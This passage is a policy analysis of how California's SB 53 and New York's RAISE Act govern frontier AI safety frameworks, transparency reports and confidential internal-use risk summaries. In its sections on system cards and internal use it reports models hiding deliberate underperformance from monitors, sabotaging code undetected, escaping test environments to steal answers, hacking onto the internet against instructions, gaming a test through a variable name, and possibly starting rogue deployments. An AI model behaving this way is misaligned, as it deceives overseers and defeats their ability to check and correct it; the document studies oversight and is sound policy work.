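| Anthropic | C+, then B- | Tiers for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, loss of control and manipulation. The institute wants numbers in place of qualitative thresholds | Covers sabotage by a model and loss of control | Two-party controls and checks on each user's access, listed among its voluntary commitments |
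| OpenAI | C+, then C+ | Two levels, High and Critical. The institute wants them to be measurable | Safeguards during development at Critical. The institute wants risks assessed before broad internal use, not after | Security controls at High in biology, chemistry and cyber |
| Google DeepMind | C+, then C | Now covers manipulation and misalignment. The institute wants measurable thresholds | Internal deployment added. Unclear who can halt a deployment independently of the executives | — |
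| Meta | D+, then C- | More detail on how harm could come about. The institute wants measurable thresholds | Provisions on loss of control | — |
| xAI | D+, then D | Has thresholds, but no procedure links a breach to a decision about deployment | No data on whether its models can automate AI research | — |

A change of a third of a grade is small when seven people choose their own weights, and a higher grade does not always mean a stronger promise. Anthropic's grade rose in the same months that, according to the institute, the company retreated from an earlier commitment to pause. The panel may have given it more credit for detail than it deducted for the retreat, but this is a guess because individual grades are confidential.

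The entry for xAI raises a legal question as well as a safety one. One of the ten matters is how a company applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments. If the institute is right that nothing in xAI's process connects a crossed threshold to a decision, the company has said very little on that matter. It might still argue that it has described its "approach", as California requires, though that argument would be harder to make in New York.

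#### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's thresholds are easier to follow than most. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold in some area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet specified those safeguards.

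The gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities. An official who had only the 2025 text would have known that OpenAI had to add some protection inside the company, but not what kind. Neither law entitled the official to a report at that point, because crossing a company's own threshold is not in itself a critical safety incident, although the crossing might appear later in an internal-use summary. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. If OpenAI put that commitment in its legal framework, it would be required to keep it.

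Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that under the same April revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This makes it hard for a state to tell whether a company has kept its word, because officials would also have to judge how dangerous the rival's model is. Stelling and colleagues worry that if several companies measure their risk against one another, they could all gradually lower their standards without breaking a promise.

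#### Who decides, and who checks

Officials can usually learn from the frameworks who gives advice within a company, but not always who can block a decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove its leadership's power to override that group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. These gaps matter most when the executives themselves are the source of the risk, since an advisory group they can overrule gives little protection against them.

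Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness across the industry. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Companies could fix these problems sooner than most other problems, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

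The frameworks vary more on outside assessment. The institute praises OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for committing to third-party audits, and it asks Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their own. Anthropic's most detailed terms for outside reviewers, including how it selects them and what access they get, are in the RSP. If its legal framework doesn't repeat those terms, California could not penalise the company for dropping them.

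Published commitments give the least detail about insiders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard meant to stop anyone from illicitly obtaining the company's model weights. On a page about its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic says that two-party controls protect its models. These controls defend against a lone thief because no employee can act alone. The page does not specify who may act as the second party. An official worried about senior staff would want to know whether a chief executive could bypass the rule by choosing a loyal subordinate. Neither law gives the official a right to an answer, though the contact person under New York's law must receive the question.

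### When a company changes its framework

Both laws require a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The company does not have to publish the review or announce that it has done one. If it decides nothing needs to change, officials will see the same document as before and will not know how thoroughly the company reviewed it. The first annual reviews under SB 53 are due around the end of 2026.

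Changes to a framework are more visible, because a company that makes a material modification must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some commitments had weakened over time and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic has argued that laws of this kind stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but a company can still abandon them openly. Neither law sets a test for a good justification or lets the state reject one, so a company could apparently justify dropping a practice by saying only that its competitors do not follow it.

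The 30 days also start when the company makes the change. A company could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 10 March, and publish the modified framework on 31 March. The transparency report for that model would have to summarise the steps taken under the framework, and an attentive reader might notice the weaker rule there. Otherwise, the public would learn of it three weeks after the model came out. Neither law defines "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change has to be published.

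Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, shows what officials can learn from a change to a framework, even though the 30-day rule did not apply to it. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. The revision added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for future safeguards, and regular Risk Reports with external review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute calls the revision a "walk-back" on pausing and wants Anthropic to reverse it. The institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

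In a post explaining the revision, Anthropic said that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years, and that it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. An official who compared the two versions could see that Anthropic had taken on new duties to publish and loosened a promise to pause, but not whether it had been close to having to pause under the old promise. That last fact would be the most useful to know, and a company can truthfully justify a revision without mentioning it.

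If the pause commitment had been in the legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and its reasons by 26 March. It published both voluntarily, so the public lost nothing this time. But Anthropic could revise the RSP again without disclosing the change and still comply with the 30-day rule.

Anthropic has redacted some passages from the public version of its new *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to protect intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board, and the trust that elects some of the board's members can read the complete text, but neither law entitles a state office to a copy.

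Anthropic's legal framework may have changed too. When the company introduced it in December 2025, it said the framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description also included harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have added this risk to satisfy the European code, in which case it probably had to publish a justification within 30 days, or the first description may have just left it out. An official who had saved the December text could quickly check which happened.

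## What do transparency reports say, and which models never get one?

A transparency report covers a single model. In it, a large developer must disclose what it found when it applied its framework to that model. The report is due only when the developer lets outsiders use the model, so a company can build a very capable model and use it internally without ever publishing a report on it.

### What must the report contain?

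Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven basic items:

- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its framework;
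- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

None of the seven basic items is about the model's dangers. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million could comply by publishing only those items, even if its own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

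SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, instead of a separate report. Anthropic had released system cards voluntarily for years and noted in December 2025 that SB 53 would soon make that kind of disclosure mandatory.

Using a system card saves companies work, but officials may have to search for what they need. Neither law requires a developer to mark which passages are there to comply with it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Its introduction includes several of the basic items, such as that Claude is multilingual and produces only text, but links to a separate Usage Policy for restrictions on use. Both laws require the report to contain the restrictions, and it is unclear whether a link is enough, since a company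 can change the linked page later.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so the card shows what the public learns about a model that its developer considers unusually dangerous.

The first two summaries, on the assessments and their results, are in a section on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

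The rating for biology and chemistry rests mainly on eight biology tests. Four concern the High level, at which a model could help a novice create a known threat. The other four concern the Critical level, at which it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help.

| Test | Level | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
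| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
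| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Astra passed three of the four High tests on that basis. It passed the third test in the table only with this adjustment, which was equivalent to about 16 of the 60 questions. The scores for the last two Critical tests come from a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, which did slightly better than the ordinary version.

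An official can see from these figures that Astra reached none of the four Critical thresholds, but can't tell whether OpenAI set the thresholds at the right level. The company calls them preliminary. It set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that this was difficult.

The cybersecurity rating depends more on judgement. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI used four public benchmarks, two internal ones and expert-led tests, and concluded that Astra met this definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warns that this score may be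 too high, because Astra's training data may have included old flaws. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI therefore also tested it on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The third summary, on outside evaluators, is spread over several sections. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's knowledge of biology, and the company Irregular tested its cyber capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring. The laws require a summary only of "the extent" of outsiders' involvement, so a company could probably comply by naming them and describing what they tested. OpenAI also reports many of their findings and some of the limits of their work. For instance,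 the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, so it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

The fourth summary, on other steps, is mainly in the sections on internal deployment and safeguards. These sections partly fill the gap the 2025 Preparedness Framework left about safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI lists encryption for saved copies of Astra, tighter access controls, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model. It also tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as the company intends) before staff can use it. An official who wondered in August what these safeguards would be could read this outline on the day Astra was released.

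#### What OpenAI disclosed beyond the law

Much of the card covers topics that have little to do with catastrophic risk, including Astra's medical answers, factual errors and treatment of users under 18. OpenAI also describes faults in its own tests. It is retiring one biology test partly because early versions of the model inferred how many answers were correct from a variable with "single_true" in its name.

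The most useful extra information for a state is probably about monitoring. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. That matters for the biology results because a test shows what a model can do only if the model is trying. However, Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke restrictions less often than its predecessor.

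OpenAI may have been required to report its monitoring tests. Catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so OpenAI would have to summarize the tests if its legal framework called for them. It reports them outside the section on its Preparedness Framework, which suggests that it considers them extra. If so, it could leave them out of the next card.

#### Shorter assessments, and later changes

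Neither law sets a minimum number of tests, and companies run fewer on less capable models. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, partly by comparing it with Claude Opus 5.5. Opus had not reached the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, and Sonnet was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet had not reached them either. Anthropic used only automated tests, without human experts or participants, to assess the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's abilities related to chemical and biological weapons.

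This sensibly saves effort, but a smaller model can be better at particular tasks. Haiku beat two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it did poorly at using those predictions to design new sequences. An official reading about a smaller model may therefore also need the card for the larger one.

Companies also change their cards after publishing them. OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card on 9 September because it thought the chart was confusing, and corrected some health scores on 22 September. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the opening summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while the main text rated it "very low". Both companies listed these changes in a log, but neither law requires a log. As with frameworks, an official who wants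 to see what a company removed needs a saved copy.

### When is a report due?

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Neither does training the model or using it inside the company, no matter how long that continues.

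A general release is the simplest case. OpenAI had to publish its transparency report for Astra by the time it released the model on 3 September, and it did. The same rule applies when a company lets anyone download a model's weights, because the definition includes copying and modification.

Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, so officials have no right to read it in advance. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published voluntarily on 7 August, gave them some warning that Astra might be Critical. In a later post, OpenAI said it would share more details of its tests in the system card at launch. Without the August announcement, the public might not have learned of the rating until 27 days later, when customers were already getting access.

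#### Selected customers

A release to selected customers also requires a report. The definition mentions "a third party", so one customer is enough. For example, Anthropic makes Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to people and organisations it has vetted, but they use it for their own work. Anthropic covers the model in the same card as Claude Fable 5.1, the version on general release.

Anthropic had already published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model without a general commercial release, according to *Section 1*, a set of third-party notes on the card. Anthropic gave partners restricted access to the model for defensive cybersecurity. That counts as use, so a report was due. Anthropic had made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, which did not require a report.

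#### Outside evaluators

OpenAI did not have to publish a report when SecureBio tested Astra before its release. This exception makes it easier for companies to get outside help early, when they can still fix what the testers find. If every outside test required a public report, companies would have a reason to delay testing or keep it in-house.

Evaluation is harder to distinguish from use when customers do both. Suppose a company gives 50 banks an unreleased model for three months, and they use it to look for flaws in their own software and send back comments. Both laws classify this access by its main purpose, even if the company calls the banks testers. If the banks were mostly protecting their own systems, the company should have published a report before they started. An outsider would find this hard to check without seeing the contracts.

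The same question could arise with Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, which OpenAI planned to offer first to "a group of testers". It mattered less because OpenAI promised a full card at launch anyway.

#### Companies under the same owner

Neither law defines "third party", so it is also unclear whether a sister company is one. If Google DeepMind let Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, use an unreleased model, Google DeepMind could argue that the model had never left the corporate group. However, Waymo is a separate company, and the legislators defined "affiliate" but did not mention affiliates when they defined "deploy". If sister companies are not third parties, a large corporate group could use a model in many businesses without publishing anything about it.

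### Which models never get a report?

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Neither law requires a transparency report on the model unless OpenAI lets a third party use it, and giving it to outside evaluators would not create that duty.

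The published reports are therefore a biased sample. A company that finds a serious problem with a model has to summarise its assessment of any catastrophic risk if it releases the model, but doesn't have to publish anything if it withholds it. Withholding the model may well be safer, but people who read only transparency reports will mostly see models that their developers judged safe enough to release. The state may learn about unreleased models through the confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

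The second example is an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI published the manuscripts in October 2026, The Next Web reported. Publishing a model's work does not require a transparency report, because the company has not made the model itself available and so has not deployed it. For the same reason, a company could use an unreleased model to design drugs or trade shares, and sell the results for years, without publishing a report.

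If OpenAI let outside mathematicians put their own questions to the model, whether it had to publish a transparency report first would depend on the purpose of the access. Spending a week checking how reliable the model's proofs are would be evaluation, which doesn't require a report. If the mathematicians used the model for their own research, OpenAI would probably have to publish one first.

Some released models don't have a report either. Both laws require one for a "new" frontier model, so California's rule does not seem to cover models released before 2026 unless the developer substantially modifies them. New York will probably not require new reports for models already on sale when its act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Models below the computing threshold need no report, although companies may publish cards for them voluntarily.

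### When does an updated model need a new report?

Companies often change a model after releasing it. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, but neither law defines that phrase. A large frontier developer sets its own test for whether a model has changed enough, explains that test in its framework, and is the first to apply it. A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework, so it doesn't have to write down any test.

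The law itself requires the report, so an attorney general could argue that a model was substantially modified even if it had not changed enough under the company's test. No court appears to have ruled on this. New York may get clearer tests because its State Senate required more detail in frameworks.

Further training that makes a model much better at biology would presumably count. A change in safeguards is a harder case. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. Anthropic released them together, so one card was enough. If a company instead released only the restricted version in January and the looser one in June, it could argue that the model was the same because no weight had changed. An attorney general could reply that both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might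 include the filters around it. That reading fits the purpose of the laws better, since removing a filter can create more risk than months of extra training.

It can also be unclear whether a new product counts as a substantially modified model. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended all day may pose different risks from a chatbot, even if both use the same model. OpenAI published the information anyway, so nobody had to decide whether dots amounted to a substantially modified model.

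A company could also make many small updates, none of them substantial, that together change a model a lot. The laws do not specify whether to compare each update with the previous version or with the last version that had a report. A well-written framework would make this clear, and an official could reasonably ask a company which comparison it uses.

### What can a company redact?

As with a framework, a developer may redact a transparency report only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. Under the five-year retention rule, a company that redacted a passage in a report published on 3 September 2026 would presumably have to keep the original until September 2031, although the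 laws do not specify when the five years begin.

Neither of the two cards discussed here contains a clear example of a company using this rule. OpenAI labels one example in the Astra card "abridged and redacted", but the label gives no reason for the redaction. The example comes from an experiment in which OpenAI told Astra to sabotage some code without a monitor noticing, and the law may not have required OpenAI to include the example at all. Anthropic's card links to an August 2026 risk report with "Redacted" in the file name, but that report is a separate document under the company's voluntary policy.

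Companies may rarely need to redact a transparency report, because the law requires only summaries of their risk assessments. A company that redacts a sensitive test result must explain the redaction and keep the result for five years. It can often avoid both requirements by describing its findings in more general terms, so the law gives it a small incentive to write less.

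## What do states learn about models used inside the company?

A developer's most capable model is often one that outsiders can't use. Staff may work with it for months before release, or the company may never release it, and no transparency report is due before release. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a voluntary risk report covering two internal models. One was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

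The internal-use summary is the only document that a large frontier developer must regularly send to a state about models it uses internally. The developer decides when to assess its models, how much of each assessment to pass on and, in California, how often to file.

### Why does internal use matter?

Staff often use models with fewer restrictions than customers do. Safety testers, for instance, work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the released model's guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a malicious insider could misuse such a version, and that poor security could give outsiders access to it.

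Internal models can also cause harm even when no malicious person is involved. Transformer describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed within a week in July 2026. In the first, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. In the second, an unreleased model known for its mathematics was told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

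A slower danger comes from companies using their models to build the next ones. Transformer reports that in six months OpenAI increased a hundredfold the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. It raises the possibility that a model could falsify a few experimental results and mislead the researchers who design its successor's safeguards, and that the company could then release the successor without noticing the problem.

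California's legislators had access to a version of this argument when they passed SB 53. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the summaries were particularly important because transparency reports cover only released models, while "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

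### The duty, word by word

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". New York's S. 8828, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same wording, which gives the company discretion in nearly every phrase.

Neither legislature specified the length or contents of the "summary". The company doesn't have to name the model, state how many people use it, or attach the assessment, and it could probably reduce the assessment's conclusion to a single word, such as "low". It would have only a weak argument for leaving out the results entirely, because a summary of a risk assessment is hardly a summary without a conclusion. The argument would be that the clause on internal use mentions only the assessment, whereas legislators listed the assessments and "the results of those assessments" separately for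 transparency reports.

Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the portal, repeats the clause without listing what a summary must contain. Cal OES might request more through a form inside the portal, but SB 53 gives it no power to make rules about a summary's contents. In New York, the DFS office could set minimum contents through its general rulemaking power.

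"Any assessment" seems to mean every assessment, so a company that made five in a quarter would have to summarise all five. A company that made none would have nothing to summarise, and neither law requires it to say so. If a quarter passes without a filing, an official can't tell whether the company made no assessment or failed to send a summary.

The word "any" may also bring in assessments by outsiders. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, whose first work will focus on models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If Apollo gave OpenAI its conclusions in March 2027, and they dealt with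 catastrophic risk, OpenAI would arguably have to summarise them in its next filing. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers only assessments a developer makes under its own framework, but legislators used that limit for transparency reports and left it out of this clause.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes assessments of smaller harms. If a company concluded that its internal agents might cause $200 million of damage to another firm, it would not have to tell either state. The definition also excludes many kinds of misuse that a company's own leaders might direct.

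The phrase "internal use" is the hardest to interpret. Legislators defined catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the clause on summaries includes only "use". It therefore arguably excludes assessments of whether thieves could steal stored model weights and of what a model might do during training. The line between training and use is blurred, since companies now train models by having them carry out long tasks with real software tools. It is also unclear whether safety testing counts as use. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face.

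A company that wanted to tell the state little could describe most of what it does with a model before release as development rather than "use". A court might not accept that. The committee's staff expected SB 53 to bring some scrutiny to the whole process, "from initial training of a foundation model all the way to post deployment". The California Legislature directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours a broad reading of "use".

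### Does a company have to make an assessment?

The duty to carry out an assessment comes from the company's own framework, which the company must follow, rather than from the clause on summaries. The framework has to cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally".

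Suppose three companies write three different frameworks:

- The first promises to assess every new model before more than 50 employees can use it.
- The second promises one assessment of internal use each year.
- The third promises an assessment whenever management believes that a model's capabilities warrant one.

The first company will have something to report soon after each new model. The second will have something new to report in only one quarter out of four. The third could use its strongest model for a year without assessing it, if management sincerely saw no need to. All three have arguably met California's requirement, but the third company's framework would probably be too vague for New York.

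The word "extensively" is more open to interpretation because neither law specifies whether it refers to the number of staff, the amount of computing power or the importance of the work. Twenty researchers who each run 500 copies of a model may pose more risk than 2,000 employees who use it to draft emails, but a company that counted only people would call only the second use extensive.

A summary can also omit a model that the company is already using. If a company starts using a model internally in January but doesn't assess it until April, it has no assessment of that model to include in its summary for January to March.

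### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of internally used models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill in several ways to address opposition, including by having companies send confidential summaries of these assessments to Cal OES instead.

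This change came late. The committee considered a version dated 5 September 2025, six days before the hearing, and staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. The analysis does not link the change to any of these groups.

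Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Because of the two changes, the public can't see the assessments, and the state has no independent auditor who might read them in full. New York's legislators copied the confidential arrangement the following year.

### How long could a state wait?

Suppose a company lets its staff start using a new model on 15 January 2027, assesses the risk immediately, and releases the model on 1 July. The public first learns about the model from the transparency report, 167 days after internal use began. The table shows when a state would learn about it, assuming the company mentions the model in its summary.

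| Filing schedule | Summary arrives | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months, on the last day of the quarter | 31 March | 75 |
| Every three months, at the deadline in New York's guidance | 30 April | 105 |
| Every six months, on the last day | 30 June | 166 |
| Once a year, on the last day | 31 December | 350 |

With quarterly filing on the last day, the state learns about the model roughly three months before the public does. With a six-month schedule, it learns one day before. With an annual schedule, officials would read about the model on the company's website half a year before the confidential summary arrived. If the company decided in June not to release the model, the summary might be the only official document ever to mention it.

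The wait also depends on when the company assesses the model. Even a company that filed every quarter would not mention a model it assessed in April until 30 June.

These delays are long compared with the pace of the technology. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) estimates that AI capabilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, a summary that arrives after five and a half months may describe a model that the company has already replaced with a much stronger one.

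California's legislature did not define a "reasonable" schedule, so a company might defend an annual one by pointing out that SB 53 requires it to review its framework only once a year. If Cal OES disagreed, it couldn't impose a shorter interval, and the attorney general would have to go to court. If New York's office rejects a schedule, the company must file every three months.

A company that asked both states for a six-month schedule might therefore end up with two different schedules. New York would receive its summary by 30 April and California on 30 June, even if the company had built the model in San Francisco. Waiting until June to send California's summary would save the company almost no work once it had written New York's, so it may well send both at the same time.

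Companies must also send "written updates, as appropriate". This probably means they must tell the office when they change their schedule. New York's wording supports that reading, because it places the phrase between the request for a schedule and the office's agreement to it. A broader reading is that a company must correct a summary between filings if its view of the risk changes. Under that reading, a company that called a risk "low" in March and discovered a serious problem in April could not wait until June to tell the state.

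### What could a full summary contain?

Only the companies and the two offices can see the summaries, and New York has not yet received any under the act. The best guide to what a summary could contain is a series of documents that companies and outside reviewers have published voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, begins with the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work. It identifies the relevant models, describes their abilities and behaviour, and builds an argument in steps, so a reader can accept one claim and dispute the next. One claim is about what Anthropic expected before testing, given its experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and another is about what its alignment tests found.

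Outside reviews show how much a conclusion can depend on details. METR has reviewed these reports since Anthropic's first one, a pilot. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in that pilot that the risk of sabotage from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of the February report about the risk from Claude models automating research and development. It found that Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Most of the company's autonomy tests were no longer informative because the model already scored near the maximum. An official who read only the conclusion would not have known that the main evidence was a staff survey.

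METR also looked at several companies together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public facts such as how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. The published report includes a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. A similar statement would be useful in a confidential summary, because an official otherwise can't judge what is missing.

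Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how frank a company can be. Judging by the contents that thezvi lists, it has a section on a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. It also discloses that, until April 2026, filters against help with biological and chemical weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

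A state might never have learned of the contractors' access from the required documents. Giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop it does not count as deployment, so it does not require a transparency report. It is unclear whether the contractors' access counts as "internal use," because they worked for outside vendors.

#### A long summary and a short one

The two summaries below are illustrations for the model in the dated example. The company and every detail are invented. The first is a full summary, with the kinds of information that appear in the public documents:

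> Between 15 January and 31 March 2027, 1,200 employees used Model A, which the company has not released. About 70% of the model's work was writing code for the company's own research, including code to train its successor. Forty safety testers had a version that does not refuse requests. Model A outperforms all the company's released models on tests of research and cyber skills. The company considers the risk of catastrophic sabotage low, mainly because its monitors check the model's actions and have found no attempt to evade them. It is only moderately confident, because Model A scored near the maximum on most tests of autonomy and the company relied partly on a survey of 25 researchers. For nine days in February, an error left one group of agents unmonitored. An outside assessor read the full assessment and thought the company had given too little weight to that failure. Apart from the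 names of the monitoring tools, this summary omits nothing that affects the conclusion.

The second is about the shortest summary that would arguably comply:

> In the first quarter of 2027, the company assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, as its framework requires. It concluded that the risk was low.

An official with the first summary could ask what happened during the nine days and check in June whether the company had fixed the problem. An official with the second would know only that an assessment had taken place and how it came out, and would not know that Model A existed.

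An attorney general could argue that the second summary is not "a compliant document", the phrase in both penalty clauses, or that calling the risk low without mentioning the nine days is misleading. But to argue that it is misleading, the attorney general would first have to learn about the nine days from someone else.

### Should the summaries stay secret?

The main argument for secrecy is that companies are more candid in private. A company will remove its doubts from a document it expects competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers to read, but in private it can admit that a test failed or that its evidence is thin. METR's work gives this argument some support. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and that four competing companies shared unpublished information about their internal models with it.

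But those companies chose to cooperate with a reviewer that could study their models and evidence in depth, while Cal OES receives whatever a company decides to send. Confidentiality makes it safer for a company to be frank with the state, but the company can still send only two sentences.

Security and competition are also good reasons to keep some facts from the public. A thief who read the full illustration would learn that 40 people can use a version of Model A that doesn't refuse requests. Details of what the monitors missed could help an attacker, and competitors would learn how far ahead the company was.

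These are weaker reasons to keep everything from the public. Both laws already let companies redact sensitive passages from their published frameworks and transparency reports, and legislators could have applied the same rule here. Anthropic has voluntarily published redacted risk reports that included some facts embarrassing to the company. Compulsory publication might not work as well, because a more reluctant company might publish something vaguer. Still, it is hard to see how security would suffer if the public knew that a company was using an unreleased model and had assessed its risks.

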